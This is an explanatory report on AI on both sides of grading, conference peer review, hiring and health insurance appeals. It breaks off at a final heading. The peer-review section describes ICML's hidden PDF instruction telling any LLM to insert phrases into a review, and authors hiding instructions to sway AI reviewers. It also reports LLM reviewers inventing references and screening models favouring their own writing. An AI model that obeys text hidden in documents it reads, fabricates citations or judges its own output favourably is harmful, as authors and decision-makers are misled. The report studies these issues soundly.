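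Schools and states usually automate grading to save money or labor. Human scoring of the redesigned tests would have cost Texas up to $20 million more a year, and the state says it saved about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024. Reports differ on how far the number of human scorers fell. The Texas Tribune reported a drop from about 6,000 to under 2,000, while the Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. Watkins notes that nearly half of university teaching staff are part-time, and these teachers have good reason to accept anything that shortens marking. A grading program eases the pressure on them but doesn't change the class sizes or contracts that cause it. Watkins suggests assigning less work so that teachers can read all of it.

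Sarah Walker, who teaches tenth-grade English in Austin, has gone back to paper and pencil to keep AI out of her students' writing. She also tells them that a machine will score their state essays, which troubles her. But her district faces a $181 million deficit, and she told the Austin Chronicle that she would probably rather the state spent its money on classrooms than on human graders.

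## AI on both sides of scientific peer review

In scientific peer review, the same people write and judge papers, unlike in schools, where students write and teachers grade. Researchers submit papers to journals and conferences and review other people's, usually without pay. A researcher can therefore use an LLM to help write a paper and to review someone else's, and receive a review of their own paper that another researcher's LLM wrote.

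Computer science has the best records of AI use in peer review. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, which receive thousands of papers at once and decide on them within months. Some conferences make the reviews public, and organisers have counted rule-breakers, explained how they caught them and, in one case, run a randomised trial.

Four large AI conferences dealt with AI differently for 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid a trap to catch reviewers who broke a ban on LLMs. One track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) screened papers with the AI detector Pangram. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used detectors only to choose which papers and reviews people should examine. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had an AI write an official review of every paper.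 AI use at these conferences is probably higher than in history or medicine, because people who build AI are presumably keener to use it than most scholars.

### More papers for the same reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). AAAI's submissions rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in a single year, and its committee of reviewers and supervisors nearly tripled to over 28,000 people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). LLMs probably contributed to this growth by making papers quicker to write. But conferences were struggling with their reviewing load before ChatGPT, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that easier writing doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the rise in submissions, in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey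 of 230 publications and institutional records.

Reviewers also use LLMs. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, half of the 1,311 reviewers and 47% of the 160 area chairs who answered said they had used an LLM while reviewing. Area chairs are senior researchers who supervise the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend a decision on each. Nearly half of the area chairs who described their use had asked an LLM to combine the reviewers' opinions. An LLM may therefore help to write a paper, its reviews and the summary used to decide whether to accept it.

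ICLR 2026 became the best-known case of AI-written peer review. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that about 21% of the conference's official reviews were written entirely by AI. Pangram sells the detector, but its false positive rate is near zero, so it is unlikely to have wrongly flagged thousands of reviews that people wrote alone. Some of the flagged reviewers may have written a draft and had an LLM reword it, since Karr and colleagues found that Pangram often flags such text.

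Conferences and journals differ on whether peer reviewers may use AI. In May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues collected the rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. About half of the conferences allowed reviewers some AI use, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. Among the journals, 58% banned it, 38% allowed some and only one had no policy. Fifteen of the 18 journals that allowed some use forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript, which is confidential.

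### The trap at ICML

ICML banned LLMs in reviewing in 2025. Its 2026 policy offered two sets of rules. Under the permissive one, reviewers could use an LLM to understand a paper, look for related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Under the conservative one, they could not use an LLM at all, except for any built into a search engine or spelling checker. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Reviewers also stated a preference, and the organisers assigned the conservative policy only to those who had chosen it or said that either was fine.

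*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the conference enforced the ban. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the LLM's answer into the review form, the phrases came with it. The organisers then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person read every match to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

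This is a kind of watermark that works without the LLM maker's help. The conference already knows which phrases to look for, so the error rate doesn't depend on how people write. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. Kim and colleagues put the chance of even one accidental match across all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. If people had written all of those reviews, an AI detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about five.

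The search found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM had used one in 795 reviews. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of theirs. Kim and colleagues count 398 of those caught as reciprocal reviewers, who have to review because they have submitted a paper themselves. ICML rejected the 497 submissions that had obliged them to review, about 2% of the total. This also penalised any co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review.

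Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the method might catch only the most careless cases. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knew about it could remove it or edit the LLM's answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. A match also proves only that an LLM processed the paper and supplied some of the words in the review. The organisers explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

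#### How many did it miss?

A survey suggests that ICML's trap missed most of the reviewers who broke its ban on LLMs. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted to using an LLM anyway. The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, who made up fewer than 5% of those under the ban. If the survey's share holds for all the rest, the trap caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the rule. The true share of rule-breakers may be higher, because respondents were more diligent than average, judging by their reviewing awards, and people may hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey.

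Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, which classified 52% of those on papers under the ban as human-written and the other 48% as AI-generated or mixed. The 48% is not a reliable estimate of how many reviews broke the ban, because the ban exempted grammar checkers, which may now contain LLMs, and because the "mixed" label was unreliable on pre-ChatGPT essays in Isley and colleagues' admissions study. But the error would have to be very large for the true share to be as low as the 1.5% of reviews that the trap caught.

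Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure which uses were allowed. Some respondents praised the trap but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get round it. Others feared that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

#### Did the ban change any decisions?

ICML could test this because it randomised some assignments. Of the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, it moved 1,686 at random to reviewers under the ban and left 15,191 with reviewers under the permissive policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0% for the first group and 26.5% for the second, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, partly because longer reviews tend to get better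 ratings. ICML also compared reviewers of the same papers whom it had randomly assigned to different policies, and again found no difference in scores.

The trial compared two policies, not reviews with and without AI. Pangram classified 59% of the reviews as human-written on papers moved to the ban, and 37% on the others. Because that gap is only 22 percentage points, the results would show any effect of AI on a reviewer's score at about a fifth of its real size. The published figures are therefore still consistent with AI use shifting an individual score by about a quarter of a point. They do rule out a large effect, so the harm that ICML punished was mainly the broken promise. That promise matters because some authors don't want their unpublished work put into an LLM, and the ban was how the conference respected that.

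### Pangram at the NeurIPS position paper track

A position paper argues for a view about a field instead of reporting new results. For its position paper track, NeurIPS required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". The chairs explained in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026) that AI text can be slick and still depart from what its authors meant, and that an author who submits it leaves reviewers the work of finding out.

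The chairs then ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, and 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It classifies a window as AI-generated if that probability is above 0.75, and the score is the percentage of windows classified this way. A score of 100% means that Pangram classified every window as AI-generated, but an author could still have written some sentences in each one.

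As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. They also ran it on papers from the NeurIPS datasets and evaluations track. The table gives the share of papers at or above each score.

| Papers | Number | 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
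| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

None of the 159 control papers from 2022 scored even 50% on Pangram, so it is very unlikely that the detector simply mistakes this sort of prose for AI writing, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%. If researchers had started to write like LLMs on their own, some of that drift should have appeared in the FAccT papers from 2025, but almost none did.

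#### A setting that changed the answer

The chairs worried that the large windows exaggerated AI use, because a few sentences might get a whole window flagged. They tried windows of about 100 and 50 words, and tested each size on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT.

| Window size | Average score of ten AI papers | AI papers scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
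| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 42.7% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 | 12.7% |
| About 50 words | 62% | 0 of 10 | – |

The chairs chose the 100-word windows. With that setting, the same detector put 12.7% of submissions above the 90% line instead of 42.7%. Neither percentage is the true share of AI-written submissions. The choice favoured authors, but it also meant that three in ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT would fall below the line. Like a policy cap, it set how much cheating to tolerate in order to avoid false accusations.

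They also tested which kinds of LLM help Pangram would flag. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 alter it in a dozen ways, from fixing the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. It never flagged a passage when the LLM had written only the last 20% or less.

Ten samples are too few to show much. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of copy-edited passages, a test of ten would find no false flags about one time in 18. The result may not conflict with the many flags on polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' experiment, because their prompt asked for a rewrite and the chairs' mildest prompts asked only for corrections. But a researcher who tells an LLM to "make this read better" may get either kind of edit without knowing which.

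#### The decisions and the objections

NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) with no ordinary right of appeal. It rejected 77 of them solely because they scored 90% or more. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had another warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers or a co-author of another rejected paper. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or left the declaration blank. A further 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until June 15 to send a version history and an analysis showing that AI had added no substantive content. The version history had to include drafts from before and just after the AI edits, as well as the final paper.

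This decision prompted Hullman's model, in which a flag can be accurate about the wording and still count against authors whose ideas are their own. The chairs accepted that such authors exist and that reviewers of these cases often can't distinguish them from the others. They argued that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions, so authors who use AI heavily should keep records. That rule is defensible for next year, when everyone will know about it, but it is harder on 2026 authors, who had to reconstruct records that nobody had told them to keep.

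The conference rejected 77 papers on a score alone, giving their authors less protection than students had at Washington State, where a detector result couldn't support a misconduct finding by itself. The penalty was lighter, since authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and the conference made no finding of dishonesty. The declaration rule seems fairer because it compares a score with something the author chose to state.

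Hullman also objected that if a conference judges papers partly by whether the prose looks human, authors will spend effort removing dashes and stock phrases, which does nothing for the research. A commenter on the post likened detection services to a protection racket, because a cautious author has reason to pay for a check before submitting. Hullman still thought the flood of questionable papers was the bigger threat for now.

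### An official AI reviewer at AAAI

AAAI accepted that reviewers would see AI opinions and supplied an AI review itself. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review in autumn 2025 received a review labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two written by people. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

The system converted each PDF to text, then examined in turn the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. People inspected the reviews that an automatic check had marked as doubtful. The whole run took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost with free credits.

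Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews on nine criteria, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six. They led most on spotting technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

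Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews an AI had written. The AI also had an advantage with authors because, unlike a human reviewer, it couldn't give a low score that might get their paper rejected. Authors preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did, but committee members preferred them too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinions. They had an LLM plant 783 errors in published papers and checked whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The system caught 64%, against 43% for a single plain prompt to the same model. Detection ranged from 76% for errors of correctness to 45% for inflated or misplaced claims of significance. This fits the survey, where the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Real mistakes may be harder to find, since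 an LLM made these errors and another judged the reviews. But people aren't good at this either. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews noticed a planted flaw.

The AI review seems to have influenced few decisions, as only 14% of committee members said it had changed their view of the paper. AAAI is repeating the pilot for its 2027 conference. It says reviewers will see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, which is a sensible change, and the AI will also summarise the reviewers' discussion for the senior members who recommend decisions.

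### How good are AI reviews?

AAAI's custom system is a poor guide to what a reviewer gets from pasting a paper into a chatbot. Fichtl and colleagues came closer to that by having three LLMs review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 from the journal Nature Communications, with prompts based on each venue's guidelines. The LLMs reviewed the same versions that the original reviewers had seen.

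The LLMs scored the ICLR papers too highly. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the open models Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave 7.9. GPT-5 ranked the papers in roughly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.62, but the other two models' scores had almost no relation to the human ones. Llama gave rejected papers a slightly higher average than accepted ones. If a fifth of reviewers copied such scores, authors would gain or lose depending on whether their reviewer used a chatbot and which one.

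The criticisms were more useful than the scores. GPT-5's ICLR reviews mentioned about half of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had together raised, while one human review typically covered about a quarter of what the others had raised. Much of that lead came from length, since GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and human reviews averaged 454. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. It also mentioned 46% of the concerns the researchers classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones. They still found many of the AI criticisms generic and unevenly supported by evidence from the paper.

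These models are already old, and AI does better in later results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had rated unusually highly, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons that disagree with each other. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at BMJ Open, but two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

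Better models have a different fault as reviewers, which is that they focus too much on the appendix. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that around 60–70% of the weaknesses listed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol concern a paper's appendix, against less than 30% for GPT-5. A long list of small faults in the appendix can make a sound paper look weak. Human reviewers, who usually don't have to read the appendix, drew 8.4% of their criticisms from it in earlier years, but 27.6% in recent reviews. The most likely explanation is that reviewers are copying points from an LLM, and this evidence doesn't depend on software that detects AI writing by its style.

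AI scores also vary from one run to the next. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a paper the same score in all ten attempts only 56.5% of the time. Few human reviewers would be that consistent over ten attempts, but a reviewer who dislikes an LLM's score can often get a different one by running the model again.

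### References that don't exist

An LLM can invent a reference with plausible authors and a title. In December 2025, GPTZero identified more than 50 invented claims in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which several reviewers had missed, according to Voss. Without the number of papers checked, this count is little evidence of how common the problem was, but it shows that reviewers don't routinely look up the papers' citations.

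ICLR had already ruled that an invented reference breaks its code of ethics. When complaints about AI-written papers and reviews spread, it announced that it would reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosure, and that reviewers who posted false claims or non-existent references could have their own papers rejected. It used AI detectors to list suspect papers and reviews, which area chairs then examined. The conference acted only if an area chair found concrete evidence of such faults. Authors could also report a bad review, with evidence.

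ICLR's rule suits the limits of the software better than NeurIPS's does. A false flag takes some of an area chair's time but doesn't harm the author, and the penalty depends on something the author can check and dispute. But area chairs at a large conference are already busy, and an AI-written paper with real references and no obvious falsehoods would pass. Missing such papers matters less at ICLR, because its policy allows authors to use LLMs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. NeurIPS had banned AI writing itself in this track, so checking references wouldn't have enforced its rule.

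Other organisers treat invented content the same way. AAAI sanctions authors for non-existent references, ICML disciplines reviewers for invented content under both of its policies, and the AAAI review system checked its own output for made-up citations.

### Who does the work

None of the four conferences has shown that AI reduced the total work of reviewing. They differ in whose work they changed.

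| Conference | Work it saved | Work it created |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | Little, since many reviews already existed | Reading every match; finding replacement reviewers |
| NeurIPS position papers | Reviews of the 178 rejected papers | Up to 123 sets of evidence for authors to prepare and chairs to read |
| ICLR | Some searching for suspect papers | Area chairs' checks of each suspect |
| AAAI | None directly, since no reviewer was replaced | Nearly 23,000 long reviews to read |

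NeurIPS has the best case for having saved time, because it removed nearly a fifth of the papers and shifted the burden of proof to authors. ICML enforced its policy after people had written reviews, including some for papers it then rejected. Agarwal and colleagues expected that some area chairs would need new reviewers and that rejected authors might stop responding. AAAI's reviews were cheap to produce but took a long time to read. If one person spent ten minutes on each, that came to about 3,800 hours, and respondents complained about the length. That extra time may have been well spent if the reviews caught errors.

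A simpler way to reduce the load is to accept fewer papers for review. AAAI now limits each author to ten submissions. Respondents to the ICML survey most often asked conferences to give each reviewer fewer papers and to match papers better to reviewers' expertise, arguing that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to LLMs. Neither approach needs AI, but the respondents' requests are hard to meet because of the same reviewer shortage that made AI attractive.

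### Using the same method twice

According to the escalation claim, each of these measures will stop working once people adapt. Wang, Li and colleagues found good evidence for the early steps of such a cycle. AI has sped up the writing of papers and reviews, some authors have hidden instructions in manuscripts to sway AI reviewers, and conferences have responded with rules and checks. The researchers found much less direct evidence that people then adapt to those rules. So the full cycle is still mostly a prediction, and it is more plausible for some measures than for others.

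ICML's trap for its own reviewers looks the weakest because it relies on prompt injection, which AI companies have strong reasons to fix, since criminals can use it to hijack AI agents. Dishonest authors exploit the same flaw, and AAAI punishes those who try it on its review system. Still, the trap caught 795 reviews even though its existence was public, which suggests that many people don't bother to evade a check they could easily beat. A second attempt would probably still catch the most careless reviewers, but fewer people overall.

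NeurIPS could use Pangram again because it can be retrained, but the results may vary with each new generation of LLMs. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed varied strongly between LLM versions and between disciplines. Honest authors would therefore be safe in a second year, but a change in the number of rejections might reflect only which LLM was popular. The chairs expect an audit trail to become normal. Cheating authors could then fake their version histories with software that is already on sale.

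AAAI's reviews face a different threat, because authors could run drafts through a similar system and revise until it finds no more problems. Some of those revisions would improve the paper, but Wang, Li and colleagues cite controlled studies in which such feedback raised a paper's scores without better evidence. An author gains little by tailoring a paper to the AI review as long as the review carries no score and people decide, so AAAI's method can keep working when used repeatedly. It would be more vulnerable if organisers, short of reviewers, started to let the AI decide.

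A search for invented references best withstands authors' attempts to get around it, because they can do so only by citing works that exist, which is what the conference wants. The search still misses a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support, and someone has to read the paper to catch that.

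## Hiring, health insurance and online platforms

Employers and health insurers usually know more and have more money than the people they make decisions about. If those people have AI too, the decisions could become fairer. AI could hardly have this effect in peer review, where mostly the same people write and judge papers. But AI on both sides could also just create more applications and appeals for everyone to deal with.

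### AI on both sides of a job application

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters described a loop in which applicants use LLMs to tailor their résumés and apply for jobs they would once have ruled themselves out of, the number of applications rises, and recruiters turn to AI to filter them. One recruiter said she did not need to double-check whom her filter removed. Recruiters have also become suspicious of résumés that match the advertisement perfectly, and some fall back on gut instinct, which is prone to bias. They reported only small gains in efficiency from using AI.

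The recruiters mostly blamed applicants, but Surati and colleagues interviewed no applicants. The recruiters also said that managers had told them to use AI. Employers were filtering résumés by keyword before LLMs, which gave applicants a reason to write for a machine. Employers also add to the volume. In a field experiment reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers who received an AI-written first draft of a job advertisement were 19% more likely to post one. The number of hires did not rise, because the extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. Jobseekers wasted time on those posts.

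#### Do screening models prefer AI writing?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before LLMs came into wide use. They removed the summary from each résumé and had an LLM write a new one from the remaining text. The same LLM then compared the two summaries, presented in random order, and chose which was stronger.

The five larger general-purpose models chose their own summaries more often than the person's, by 67 to 82 percentage points after adjustment for features of the writing such as length and tone. The gap was 82 points for GPT-4o, which means it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Three models preferred their own summaries even where human readers, who did not know the source, had judged the person's to be better. Only 18 people made these judgments, on 30 pairs each.

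Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, four applicants were picked for interviews from a pool of ten résumés, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries written by the screening model. Applicants who had used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

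They also tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the screening model and two much smaller models that had little preference for their own writing. The table shows the self-preference that remained.

| Screening model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
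| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Part of the vote's apparent improvement may be noise, because adding two voters who tossed a coin would also halve the bias, from 82% to 41%. Such noise would make the screening less biased without making it better at finding good candidates.

These models date from 2024. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones to test what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven LLMs each wrote a cover letter for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement. Nine of the LLMs scored the candidates from 1 to 10, making 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favored LLM's letters gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12. Letters by two small models that run on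 a laptop came last in both cases.

A preference that small can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 candidates per job by their CVs, then added letters written by LLMs. Even when everyone used the same LLM, about two of the top 25 lost their places because the letters changed the scores. In the worst pairing, where all the strong candidates used the weakest LLM and all the others used one of the best, about two more lost their places. Real applicants would never divide so neatly, so the usual effect must be smaller. Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will be limited to small local models, but most people without a subscription probably use a free chatbot instead. The experiment included no letters by people, so it doesn't show how someone who writes unaided would fare.

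The EU's AI Act classifies AI for hiring as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the resulting duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

#### What a cover letter used to show

Even an unbiased screening model is of little use if cover letters no longer carry information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short projects. Before LLMs, a cover letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took abler workers less effort, so it was evidence of ability. After LLMs spread, employers paid much less for it, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. In a simulation of the extreme case, where letters revealed nothing, employers hired the ablest fifth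 of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded after the site launched its own AI letter-writer in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a reply and the worker's reputation score, based on past jobs there, rose by 22%. Total hiring did not change. Employers had shifted towards workers' records, which are harder to fake, and this put newcomers at a disadvantage. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar theoretical result. The more applicants differ in their ability to polish an application, the closer the best hiring rule comes to using the observable record alone. They propose hiring people with strong records directly and judging some of the others on what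 they submit.

*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. In its experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour market, employers hired those who got writing help 8% more often, and there was no sign that employers were less satisfied afterwards. The tool improved résumés but did not write them, so it may have helped employers see ability that poor writing had hidden. But jobs are limited, and some of the gain may have come at the expense of applicants without the tool. According to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), economists at Tilburg University found that ChatGPT improved cover letters without improving anyone's chances, because it mainly polished the generic passages while recruiters looked for personal motivation.

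#### Software that watches interviews

Applicants can also get AI help during a video interview, and companies sell software to catch those who do. Fabric, which sells an AI interview platform, found signs of cheating in 38.5% of nearly 20,000 interviews, according to SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills*. Fabric benefits from a high figure, which would include any false alarms. CheatProof.ai's *AI Cheating Detection for Technical Interviews* advertises an accuracy above 90%. Suppose such a product catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 10% of honest candidates, and that 20 of 100 candidates cheat. It would flag 18 cheaters and 8 honest people, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong.

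Recruiters also mistake people for AI without software. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had taken for AI. The share of candidates rejected this way could be far smaller.

Honest applicants bear much of the burden. Allwork.Space's *Employers Are Changing Job Interviews To Catch AI Cheating* (2026) reports that some employers now ask remote candidates to pan the camera around the room or wave a hand in front of their face. Employers also have more work. In a survey of 1,347 recruiters and managers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, more than half had added a human interview, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). About two fifths said that AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might otherwise have missed.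 Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back some in-person interviews. On balance, AI in hiring has mostly added volume, and the most dependable responses so far have used work records and face-to-face conversation.

### Health insurance: AI denials and AI appeals

American health insurers often require prior authorization, so a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Insurers may also refuse to pay a claim after treatment. The insurers act first by refusing, and patients then use AI to contest the refusals, although doctors and hospitals use AI too. Céline Gounder's *The “AI vs AI” Era of Medical Claims* describes how one AI turns a visit into notes, another turns the notes into billing codes, and the insurer's AI then reviews the claim.

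*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI. That figure covers many tasks, including disease management. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers*, which summarises a PBS television report, puts the figure at 71% for utilization management, the process insurers use to approve or refuse care.

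Neither number shows that AI makes insurers refuse more care. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms denied care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). The insurers' trade association says its members use AI responsibly and that the technology speeds up claims. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many insurers don't document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. Wrongful refusals were common before AI, and the fear is that cheaper reviews will lead to more of them.

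#### Why a patient's bot is different

The case for using AI to appeal insurance denials is that few patients appeal, but those who do usually succeed. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of prior-authorization denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, according to KFF figures in Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 were appealed, 93 of those were overturned, and the other 885 were never appealed.

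People probably appeal when their case is strong, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor supplies a missing document. So the unchallenged denials can't all be as weak as the challenged ones. But if insurers would have overturned only a quarter of them on appeal, that is another 221 patients who missed out on care the insurer should have approved. Patients with plans under the Affordable Care Act appeal even less, contesting under 1% of denied in-network claims. (Slashdot's summary gives the total as 73 million Americans, but that must be the number of claims, since far fewer people have these plans.)

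To appeal a denied claim, a patient has to answer the insurer's reasons with plan rules and medical evidence, which is hard for someone who is ill. Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026) reports that Claimable, a start-up that trained its AI on insurance law and medical literature, writes and files the appeal for $50. Claimable sometimes sends copies to executives, politicians and journalists. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health offer free appeal tools.

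AI tools that help patients appeal insurance denials are the strongest case for answering AI with AI among these fields. A patient without a lawyer faces an insurer with specialists and software, and the tool reduces that disadvantage. Patients also don't compete with each other as job applicants do. When an AI-written letter gets one applicant an interview, someone else usually loses it, but an insurer that pays one valid claim still owes payment on the next. Even if half of the new appeals failed, doubling the number of appeals in Medicare Advantage would help about 58 more patients per 1,000 denials.

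The evidence that the letters themselves work is thinner. It comes mainly from the companies and from patients who spoke to reporters, and it does not include a comparison with similar patients who wrote their own. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, encouraged patients to try the tools, but she expects insurers to respond with more AI of their own. She argues that insurers profit from denials, and she would rather have a system that produced fewer illegal ones. Her prediction is plausible, since an insurer could use AI to reject appeals as quickly as claims. Patients would then need the tools to get care, and those who did not know about them would be worse off than before.

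#### Where the law requires a person

Some states have tried to prevent that. By late 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had banned insurers from using AI as the sole decision-maker in denials, according to *AI vs. AI*, a Stateline report reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet. In Nebraska, AI output can't be the only basis for denying, delaying or modifying care. Texas goes further and doesn't let AI make adverse decisions about medical necessity. Insurers there can use it only for administrative support and fraud detection, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A federal rule has allowed Medicare Advantage plans to use AI since January 2024, but not to replace a human decision.

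A human decision protects patients only if the person looks at the case. Economy for Everyone cites Cigna's PxDx review system, in which each claim took 1.2 seconds. A law that requires only a signature would permit reviews that short, so regulators would also need to know how long reviewers spend and how often they overrule the software. The Texas and Nebraska laws make the patient's letter more useful, because it can persuade a person who has to make the decision.

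### Substack's scan button

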